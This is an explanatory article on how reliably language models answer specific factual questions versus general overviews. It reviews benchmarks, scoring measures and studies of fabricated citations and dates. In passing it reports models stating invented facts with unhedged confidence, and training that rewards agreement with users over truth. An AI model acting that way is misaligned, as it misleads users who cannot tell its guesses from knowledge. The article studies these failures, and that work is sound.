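# How reliable language models are on specific factual questions and on general overviews

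## What counts as a general or a specific question, and how answers go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to explain subjects, look up facts and prepare for meetings. Their replies read smoothly whether or not they are true. Researchers call a smooth falsehood a hallucination, though the word now covers several different failures. How often hallucinations occur depends heavily on the request. A model can explain a well-known subject accurately and then make up a date when the user asks for one from a particular person's career.

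Ilse Varnholt, a hydrologist invented for this example, ran a national flood agency. She has a short encyclopedia entry and appears in a few dozen news stories, but few people outside her field would recognise her name. A user sends three requests to a chatbot that cannot search the web.

The user first asks for an overview of flood forecasting. The chatbot correctly explains that forecasters feed rainfall readings, weather predictions and river gauge measurements into models of how water moves off the land and down the channel, and that they can warn hours ahead on a small, steep river and days ahead on a large one. The user then asks what year Varnholt took over the agency. The chatbot answers "2014" without marking it as a guess, but she took over in 2017. Finally, the user asks for five interview questions for her. The chatbot suggests these: What drew you to your field? What has been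 your greatest challenge? How is technology changing your work? What advice would you give to young people? What comes next for you? They contain no false claims, but all five would suit a heart surgeon or a football coach just as well.

A request for a general overview lets the model choose which facts to mention, while a specific question requires the reply to supply something particular, such as a year or questions that fit Varnholt and few other people.

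There are many real examples of models giving the wrong year. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). None gave the right title or the right year, 2001. The researchers also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Models seem to have particular trouble with dates. *FactNet* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on dates, quantities, places and relations between things, and found the most errors on dates and relations.

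### Breadth, rarity and wording

When people say that models fail on "specific" questions, they may be referring to the question's breadth, the rarity of its subject, or its wording. Breadth is how much choice the question leaves about what to include. Rarity is how seldom the subject appears in the model's training text. Wording here means how much of the information needed for an answer is already in the question. Studies often vary more than one of these at once.

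How broad a question is and how much has been written about its subject can vary independently. "In what year did Marie Curie win her first Nobel Prize?" is as narrow as the question about Varnholt, but the answer, 1903, appears in countless texts. "Tell me about Ilse Varnholt's career" is broad, but the breadth helps little because the model has few facts to choose from. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes broad requests about things that do not exist, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Even with a request this broad, any detail a model gives about the animal is made up. Such tests are also relevant to real but obscure subjects, because in *PhantomBench* (2026) models behaved on invented concepts much as they did on rare ones.

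Outsiders usually can't count how often a fact occurs in a model's training text, so they estimate its rarity in other ways. Bang and colleagues scored Wikipedia pages by how central they are in the site's network of links, then sorted them into ten groups from hardest to easiest.

Wording is the easiest of the three to overlook. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, classified the ways a question can leave out information its answer depends on. It may lack a necessary detail ("what's the capital?", with no country) or use an ambiguous name, such as "the Giants", which is both a football team and a baseball team. It may also leave the perspective or level of detail open, or ask for the "best" of something without giving a standard. Their automatic classifier flagged 16% of the questions in one widely used test and 53% in another. When a model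 rewrote the flagged questions to fill the gaps, scores rose in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o's score on one test rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. However, the rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so these gains are an upper limit.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, isolated the effect of wording more cleanly by putting 142 factual questions to five models in two versions, one complete and one without the name or thing the question was about. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, the share of wrong answers was 52.0%, up from 39.1% for the complete versions. The models were wrong more often on specialist questions than on general ones, 57.4% against 34.0%, but removing the detail multiplied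 the odds of error by about the same factor in both groups, which suggests that wording has its own effect. The results are weaker evidence about rarity, since about half of the specialist questions came from a test whose designers wrote them to trip models up.

Adding information to a question often makes it both more specific, in the everyday sense, and easier to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about which case "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law". Many cases could fit. The revised version asks for the Privy Council case decided in 2020, and only one case fits. The same applies to the interview questions for Varnholt. If the user pastes her biography into the request, she is still as obscure and the task is still as broad, but the model now has information to work from.

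Comparisons that ignore these distinctions can mislead. In *HalluLens*, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 45% of the short questions it attempted, while only 29% of the claims in its long answers lacked support. But Bang and colleagues drew the short questions from all ten groups of pages, and the long ones from only the five easiest to keep obscure subjects out. Some of the gap must come from that choice and some from the different ways of scoring, so breadth can't explain all of it.

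### Four ways an answer can turn out

A model can respond to the question about Varnholt's appointment in four ways. It can give the correct year, 2017. It can fabricate an answer, which means stating something specific and plausible that is false or has no source, such as 2014. It can give a generic answer, such as "after many years in water management", which fits nearly anyone who runs a flood agency. Or it can abstain by saying that it does not know, declining to answer, or asking which agency the user means.

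Researchers disagree about which bad answers count as hallucinations. In their survey *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) include all unverifiable content, even when nobody can show it to be false. They exclude vague replies, such as calling Paris "the capital of a European country" when the user wanted its name, because these fail to inform without being hallucinations. Bang and colleagues object to treating every factual error as a hallucination. They argue that a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date and needs newer information, whereas a model that invents a bookstore needs to learn when to abstain. This distinction is reasonable, but a grader who has only an answer key cannot apply it.

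Scoring often fails to separate generic answers from non-answers. The clearest case is SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. (*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned successor with 1,000 questions.) An answer counts as incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge, so a reply that names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too is incorrect. A reply that contradicts nothing but does not contain the answer is graded "not attempted", so "a Dutch forward" gets the same grade as "I don't know". Jackson and colleagues use a middle grade, "partially correct", for a reply that is accurate but not detailed enough, such as 25 where the answer is 24.8.

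*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives replies to questions about images two separate scores, one for covering the essential facts and one for not contradicting any. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% against 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 67.7%). A single score would have put the two models close together and hidden this difference.

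Requests for clarification can also be misgraded. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample, but both had been marking replies like "which team do you mean?" as wrong answers. The researchers had to relabel 247 replies as abstentions.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a model receives 100 questions like the one about Varnholt's appointment. It answers 50 correctly, fabricates answers to 20, gives generic replies to 10, and abstains on 20. The grader follows the SimpleQA rule and counts all 30 generic replies and abstentions as not attempted.

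Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, here 50%. The error rate among attempts leaves out the 30 unanswered questions and is the share of the rest that the model gets wrong, here 20 out of 70, or 29%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a third, widely circulated figure, the "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, which gives 20 out of 50, or 40%. The firm also publishes a net score, the correct answers minus the wrong ones as a share of the total.

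Now let the same model guess on the 30 questions it had left open, and let three of the guesses come good.

| Measure | With abstentions | Guessing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 53% |
| Error rate among attempts | 29% | 47% |
| "Hallucination rate" (wrong out of all not correct) | 40% | 100% |
| Net score | 30 | 6 |

A model can have both higher accuracy and a higher error rate than another. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA. The company's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got 76% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong. The leading models still differ by measure. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial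 Analysis test, at 79%, while two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Long answers need to be scored differently because they can mix true and false claims. Researchers split the text into separate claims and look each one up. For example, Bang and colleagues break a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag into claims about its chrysanthemum, its white background and its square shape. Factual precision is the share of claims that a source supports. If the 70 specific answers above appeared as claims in a set of career profiles, precision would be 50 out of 70, or 71%. Adding 130 easy, true statements about flood agencies would raise it to 180 out of 200, or 90%, but the same 20 fabrications would still be in the text. A model writing an overview is free to add safe material in this way. A very short answer can score well too, so Bang and colleagues also check that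 it contains enough supported claims.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and found that the stated confidence was consistently higher than the models' accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times, and found that the more often a model's most common answer recurred, the more likely it was to be right.

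### How a model gets its answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. The model learns which continuations are likely, from text that isn't labeled as true or false. "The capital of France is" has the same continuation in thousands of places, but the year of Varnholt's appointment may appear in three, so several recent years look about equally plausible after "she took over the agency in". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove under simplified conditions that one-off facts of this sort lead to errors after pretraining even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

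The later stages of training, called post-training, turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate good replies to sample requests. They also have people or other models rate replies, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Where a program can check the result, its checks can replace the ratings. These stages can reduce fabrication and teach a model to abstain, but they can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues point to sample replies containing facts the model never learned in pretraining, which train it to assert things without a basis, and to ratings that favour agreement with the user over truth.

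### What each kind of study can show

In side-by-side experiments, such as the one by Sadi and colleagues, researchers keep the subject the same and change one feature of the request. If errors rise, the change caused the increase, at least for those questions and models. Question tests such as SimpleQA lack this control, but they are larger and give exact rates for many models. These rates describe hard questions, because Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. The rates also may not carry over to long answers, a question Wei and colleagues left open. Claim checking measures the accuracy of long answers directly, but its results depend on the reference source. For example, a true claim may count as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it.

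Field records come from systems in ordinary use, so they show what users encounter. They include groundedness, which is measured only on responses that make claims about the world and is the share of those responses whose claims are supported by a known source. Nobody controls who asks what, so a difference between two kinds of request may come from a difference in subject.

Finding the causes of errors requires other methods. Theoretical work can prove that certain errors must follow from stated assumptions, but it doesn't give the error rate of any particular chatbot. Researchers can also trace the activity inside a network while it answers, and some alter that activity to see whether the answer changes. In training experiments, researchers train copies of one model on different examples or rewards and compare the results. This is the most direct way to test the claim that training a model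 to be interesting, engaging or well liked makes it fabricate more, because two finished products differ in too many other ways.

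## Experiments that vary how specific the request is

The cleanest way to measure the gap between overviews and specific questions would be to ask one model for both on the same subject, many times, and check every claim in the replies. Few studies use a design close to this. LongFact, a test of long answers, has one set of prompts about concepts and another about particular objects, so the subject changes along with the kind of request. The closest to a direct comparison is a small study of invented references.

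### General and specialised reviews of the same disorder

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders in June 2025. Major depression is widely known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance, least of all. For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote a general review of causes, burden on society and treatments, and a specialised review of the evidence for digital treatments. The researchers used a new session for each prompt and asked for about 2,000 words with at least 20 citations to peer-reviewed work.

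The researchers then searched for all 176 citations in Google Scholar and other databases, and finally in the journals' own volumes. If no real publication closely matched the title and authors, they counted the citation as fabricated. GPT-4o had fabricated 35 of the 176, or 20%. A real citation counted as accurate only if every detail was right, including the page numbers. The last column of the table gives the share of all citations that were both real and free of errors.

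| Disorder | Review | Fabricated | Accurate, of real citations | Accurate, of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | General | 1 of 35 (3%) | 26 of 34 (76%) | 74% |
| Depression | Specialised | 3 of 33 (9%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 45% |
| Binge eating | General | 6 of 36 (17%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 50% |
| Binge eating | Specialised | 11 of 24 (46%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 33% |
| Body dysmorphic | General | 10 of 31 (32%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 10% |
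| Body dysmorphic | Specialised | 4 of 17 (24%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 41% |

For depression and binge eating, the specialised review had a larger share of fabricated citations than the general one, although only the binge eating difference was statistically significant. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had more fabrications than the specialised one, and only three of the 21 real citations were free of errors. Across all three disorders, GPT-4o fabricated 17% of citations in the general reviews and 24% in the specialised ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The fabricated share differed more clearly between disorders, at 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

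These results are more consistent with an effect of rarity than of breadth, and the specialised reviews were also on rarer subjects. Linardon and colleagues note that there have been more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen for binge eating and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. The 20 citations requested on digital treatments for binge eating therefore outnumbered the trials. GPT-4o gave only 17 citations on body dysmorphic disorder, fewer than requested, which may have reduced the number it fabricated.

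Both kinds of review also required citations, which are specific facts, so the study compares only how broad the subjects were. In the general review of body dysmorphic disorder, the broad subject did little to prevent citation errors when the prompt required 20 references. The researchers did not check the prose of the reviews, so the overviews may have been accurate apart from their references.

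The biggest weakness is that GPT-4o answered each prompt only once. The significance tests treat the citations as independent observations, but each row of the table comes from a single reply, whose citations may succeed or fail together. Fabrication rates can also differ widely between single replies when both topics are narrow. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in intensive care for the brain. Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on dangerously high pressure inside the skull and nine of its ten on brain monitoring.

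The same study suggests that newer models still have the problem when they work from memory. Seifi and Seyfi turned off web search and told the models not to fabricate, but Grok-4 still fabricated 50% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and DeepSeek-V3 8%. The study included no general reviews for comparison.

Earlier work on citations doesn't settle how breadth affects reliability either. Linardon and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which McGowan and colleagues asked Google's Bard for references on a broad topic, hallucinations in schizophrenia, and on a narrow one, the use of language-processing software to assess suicidal behaviour. None of the ten references on the broad topic was accurate. All five on the narrow topic had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) used 42 topics,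 so it is less affected by a single odd reply. Many of the topics were as broad as the original purpose of Stonehenge, yet GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

### The same question with its subject removed

Sadi and colleagues used pairs of complete and incomplete questions that had the same subject but different wording. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any replies, but they list nine departures from their plan.

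In their main comparison, errors rose from 39.1% to 52.0% of attempts when the question's subject was removed. But the models left about a third of the incomplete questions unanswered, so the two figures cover different sets of questions. If the models mostly skipped the hard ones, the 52.0% would be too low. The researchers therefore also looked at the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. The model was right only on the complete question in 97 of these cases and right only on the incomplete one in 20. This is a net rise in errors of 16 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.9 points in the main comparison.

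Across all questions, including those the models left unanswered, the share answered correctly fell from 59.9% to 31.8% when the subject was missing, and the share answered wrongly fell from 38.5% to 34.5%. Both shares fell because the models asked for clarification more often. For a question like "Of which tribe was this chief?", asking which chief is the best reply available.

The size of the effect varied between models. The share of attempts that were wrong rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

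Some of these errors might be true statements about a different subject rather than fabrications. The incomplete questions kept the original answer key, so a model that had a different chief in mind and named that chief's tribe correctly was still marked wrong. Such a reply fails a user who meant Geronimo, and the user can seldom tell that the model assumed someone else. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated which subject the model had assumed or pointed out that something was missing.

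The models' tone was not much help in spotting wrong answers. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to be a good warning. A reader who compared one right and one wrong answer by the strength of their wording alone would pick out the wrong one 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. Wrong answers to incomplete questions were hedged about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Sadi and colleagues connect this readiness to guess with tests that give no credit for declining to answer.

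The comparison between specialist and general questions (57.4% of attempts wrong versus 34.0%) is much less secure. "General" here means general knowledge, the sort a pub quiz covers. Every question in both groups asks for one particular answer rather than an overview.

The two groups also come from different tests. Of the 78 general questions, 59 are from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 19 are from a school geography exam. Of the 64 specialist questions, 34 are from TruthfulQA, which is designed to lead models to repeat popular falsehoods, and the rest are from exams in clinical knowledge and law. A question about a popular myth can be hard even though the subject is familiar and many books give the correct answer.

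The error rate depended greatly on the source of the questions. On complete questions, the models were wrong in 18.4% of their attempts at TriviaQA, 45.3% at TruthfulQA and 58.3% at clinical knowledge. Geography, which belongs to the general group, had the highest error rate, 64.4%, largely because of faulty questions. Fourteen exam questions asked "which of the following" without showing the options, so nobody could have answered them from the text alone. With these removed, the error rate was 54.5% for specialist questions and 28.6% for general ones, so the faulty questions had not caused the gap. The effect of wording also remained, at 34.1% against 48.8%.

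The study's first registered hypothesis concerned specialist subjects and missing information together. Models were wrong on 28.9% of the complete general questions they attempted and on 67.2% of the incomplete specialist ones. Because both factors changed at once, the 38-point difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Unspecific wording in a large collection of questions

The effect of missing information also appears in a much larger study without a controlled change in wording. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 questions from 13 existing tests. They used a language model to write six paraphrases of each question, had GPT-4o answer each paraphrase, and compared the answers with the reference answer. They classed a question as "risky" if at least four of the six answers failed and "safe" if none did. They then examined how risk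 varied with 17 features of the wording, including negation, rare words and nested clauses.

Lack of specificity had the strongest link with higher risk: unspecific questions had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a riskier category. Among questions that were similar in their other features and in the tests they came from, unspecific ones were still about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky. Technical subject matter and the presence of names had almost no link with risk, with odds ratios of 1.003 and 1.009, where 1 means no association.

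Those last two results don't rule out a special difficulty with specific subjects, because neither feature measures how rare the subject is. A question about Marie Curie and one about Ilse Varnholt both contain a person's name. If models do well on famous names and badly on obscure ones, the two effects can cancel out.

Watson and colleagues give "Tell me about Tesla." as an example of an unspecific request, because the user might mean the company, its cars or its shares. Their specific alternative asks for the highlights of Tesla's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2024 in five bullet points. Many requests for a general overview are unspecific by this definition, but the results do not necessarily mean that such requests are more likely to produce errors. The study analysed questions from tests with reference answers, so its results apply to questions that leave out something needed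 to identify the expected answer. A model that responds to "Tell me about Tesla." with a sound page on the company has made no error that such a test could detect.

Scoring against an answer key can also exaggerate the harm. Huang and colleagues examined a question about who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Richard Wagner, and the grader marked this wrong because the answer key has Felix Mendelssohn. Both men wrote famous wedding music, and the tune people call "Here Comes the Bride" is Wagner's. Clearer wording would fix the score without the model knowing anything more. Huang and colleagues raised scores by rewriting questions, with GPT-4o going from 37.0% to 57.3% on a test made from real Google searches. Some of the gain probably came from fixing scoring problems like this one.

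Watson and colleagues did not add or remove information from the questions, so the unspecific questions may differ from the specific ones in ways they did not measure. They tested only GPT-4o, which also labelled many of the features. Sadi and colleagues partly address the first problem by changing the wording of the same question, and their results point in the same direction.

Making a question longer or more detailed is not enough to make the answer reliable. After adjustment for other features, questions that named a time, place or condition were no less risky than those that did not. Irrelevant details, such as a mention of the user's favourite mug in a request for a sum, were associated with higher risk. Supplying information that contains the answer helps far more. When GPT-4o had a supporting passage to read, 8.0% of questions were risky, compared with 44.5% when it had to write an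 answer without one, although the mix of questions also differed.

Other researchers use "specific" in nearly the opposite sense. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, tested older models on rough estimates, such as how many golf balls it would take to raise the oceans over all the land. They called a question "standard" if it was clear, neutral and concise, and "specific" if it was unclear or depended on the particulars of a case. With the plainest prompts, GPT-4 scored 0.511 out of 1 on standard questions and 0.467 on specific ones. Given these definitions, the result is closer to Watson and colleagues' finding that unclear wording harms performance than to evidence that specificity does.

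### Specific wording and a demand for a specific fact

Specific wording in a request can reduce a model's errors by giving it information, but asking it to supply a specific fact can increase them. Both effects can occur in a single request.

Suppose a model has learned only that Varnholt was appointed between 2014 and 2018, with each year equally likely. It will be right if asked for the decade, but it has a one in five chance of giving the right year and about a one in 1,800 chance of giving the exact day. If the user writes "she" instead of a name, and the model picks at random among four women who have run such agencies, its chance of giving the right answer about the right person falls to a quarter of what it was.

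| Fact demanded | Wording names Varnholt | Wording fits four women |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 100% | 25% |
| Year | 20% | 5% |
| Exact day | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Wording a request more clearly moves it from the right column to the left, and asking for finer detail moves it down the table. A user who does both may end up better or worse off. For example, the request about Tesla's earnings call is clear, but it asks for the contents of one particular call. A model that has learned little about that call must abstain, stay vague or invent five bullet points.

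In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) kept the question fixed and varied how exact an answer had to be. They asked ChatGPT, "When was Mark Bils born?", and its replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils, an economist, was born on 1 December 1958. All three replies gave the right year but added a wrong day and month, although the question did not require that much detail.

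Yona and colleagues then added less specific correct answers to about 12,000 questions. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, they accepted Essex or England as well as Westcliff-on-Sea. This barely raised the scores of ordinary replies, because the models usually gave a specific answer. But when the researchers drew several replies to each question and had a model state only what those replies had in common, accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rare subjects. Some improvement is inevitable, since a broader answer is easier to get right, but the larger gain for rare subjects suggests that the models often had rough knowledge of an obscure person or place and lacked only the detail.

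Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, found a similar trade-off on SimpleQA, using the small model Llama 3 8B. They collected 100 answers to each question and had GPT-4o write a series of statements, each vague enough to cover more of those answers than the last. As the statements became vaguer, they became less informative but more accurate, under a grader that did not penalise vagueness. Accuracy also rose on a second, easier test. A model they trained to make such changes turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into "born in the year 1994" and, when they required more confidence, into a claim that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate.

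In a long answer, a model can also avoid a doubtful detail by leaving it out. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model trained to meet a requested level of factual precision. The training examples kept high-confidence claims and removed just enough of the others to reach the target. When the model was asked for complete accuracy, 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, while none of the comparison methods' answers did. A user who asks for an overview of flood forecasting may never notice that a doubtful date is missing, but a model asked for the year of Varnholt's appointment can leave it out only by failing to answer.

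## Tests with one correct answer

A question like what year Varnholt was appointed has one right answer, so a grader can check a response in seconds. Researchers can ask thousands of such questions, and many published figures on how often models get facts wrong come from these tests. The model usually has to answer without web search, so its score reflects what it learned in training.

### Writing the questions and keeping them out of training data

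A good test question has exactly one answer that doesn't change over time. To build the SimpleQA test, Wei and colleagues had people write questions and kept only those that a second person independently answered the same way. They still estimated that about 3% of the reference answers were wrong.

Newer tests use language models to write the questions, which is cheaper. Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience this way from official documentation and other authoritative sources. Their program revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or that concerned the source rather than the subject. For example, it dropped a question asking for the exact date when the documentation for the programming language Python 3.13 was last changed. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard, much as Wei and colleagues had done with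 OpenAI's models.

Bang and colleagues had a model write each short question in HalluLens about a randomly chosen section of a Wikipedia page. In a separate step, a model wrote the reference answer using only that section, and the researchers discarded questions with answers longer than ten words. In a sample they checked, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct. Another model graded the tested models' replies, and about 96% of its judgments were correct. Because the answer key and the grading both contain errors of this size, a gap of one or two points between models is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

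Once a test is online, its questions and answers can end up in the training text of later models, which can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Bang and colleagues believe this has happened to TruthfulQA. To avoid the problem, they generate 5,000 new questions for every run. Scores on these sets are stable, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs.

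Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. In October 2026 it compared the net scores of 86 models on the two sets. Models that had memorised the public questions would have done better on them, but scores on the public set were 0.2 points lower on average.

### Rare subjects

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) links a model's accuracy on quiz questions to the number of documents in its training text that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers also deleted relevant documents from a training set and trained a smaller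 model on the rest. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell, so the shortage of relevant documents itself causes at least some of the errors.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about facts such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 answered 19% correctly, just three points more than GPT-J, a much smaller model. Increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on questions about popular subjects.

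Later models still do worse on rare subjects, but some make more errors while others decline more questions. Bang and colleagues compared results across their ten groups of Wikipedia pages, from obscure to prominent. GPT-4o got more of its attempts wrong on the most obscure pages. The error rate of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, stayed fairly level, but the Llama models declined more of the obscure questions. Over the whole test, Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of questions and got 27% of its attempts wrong, while GPT-4o declined only 4% and got 45% of its attempts wrong. A user asking about Varnholt would more often get no answer from Llama 3.1 405B and a false one from GPT-4o.

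### SimpleQA and its verified version

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, does not sort its questions by rarity. At release, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and left 1% unanswered, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and left 35% unanswered. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o got 61% wrong and Claude got 56% wrong. Researchers have since rerun the test with stated penalties for wrong answers.

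The original set had some wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics. *SimpleQA Verified*, from researchers at Google, addressed these problems by removing questions and rechecking the answers. Its main score, F1, is an average of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct, calculated so that it stays low if either figure is low. In the earlier 100-question example, the model that got 50 right and 20 wrong scores 59 if it leaves the other 30 unanswered. If it guesses on them, its score falls to 53, even though its accuracy rises. When the test was released in September 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6.

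### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. When Jackson and colleagues released the test in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%. Only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

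The highest accuracy has since risen quickly, to 57% for GPT-5.5, then 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. The last figure comes from version 1.1 of the test, which is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models.

Improvement on the "hallucination rate" has been less even. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The settings affect these figures. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% was at high effort, and Artificial Analysis lists the same model at 4% at medium effort.

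The rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40. The remaining 16 are abstentions and any partly correct answers. The table shows what each of the four rates would mean for a model with the same 60 correct answers.

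| "Hallucination rate" | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 60 | 24 | 16 | 29% |
| 50% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| 11% | 60 | 4 | 36 | 6% |
| 4% | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |

Real models differ in accuracy too, so accuracy and the "hallucination rate" can rank them in opposite orders. At the launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Haiku's rate was lower because, when it did not have the correct answer, it was much more likely to decline to answer than to give a wrong one.

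Neither figure measures how reliable a model's answers are when it does answer. The published numbers imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, GPT-5 was therefore wrong in about 56% of its attempts and Haiku in about 58%, so their answers were about equally unreliable despite the large gap in their "hallucination rates".

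Claude Fable 5.2 shows the reverse. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which gives it a "hallucination rate" close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. But only about 13% of the answers it attempted were wrong.

A model may also have a low rate without knowing much. In an earlier set of results from Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. This tiny model probably knows few of the answers and declines to answer nearly all the other questions.

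### Questions about things that do not exist

A wrong answer to a real question may come from a faulty memory, an outdated source or a mistake in the answer key. Questions about invented things avoid this uncertainty because any description of them must be made up. *PhantomBench* (June 2026) contains 62,411 such inventions, made by recombining pieces of real names and technical terms.

The researchers made new terms by replacing about half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". They made names of events, works and places by joining a common pattern to a rarer word from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any term or name that appeared in a collection of more than three billion documents. A later web search suggested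 that 4.6% of the inventions in a sample did exist, but removing them did not change the findings.

The researchers asked whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it originated and where it was discovered or took place. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of replies that treated an invented term as real, on a subset of about 1,000 terms.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
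|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

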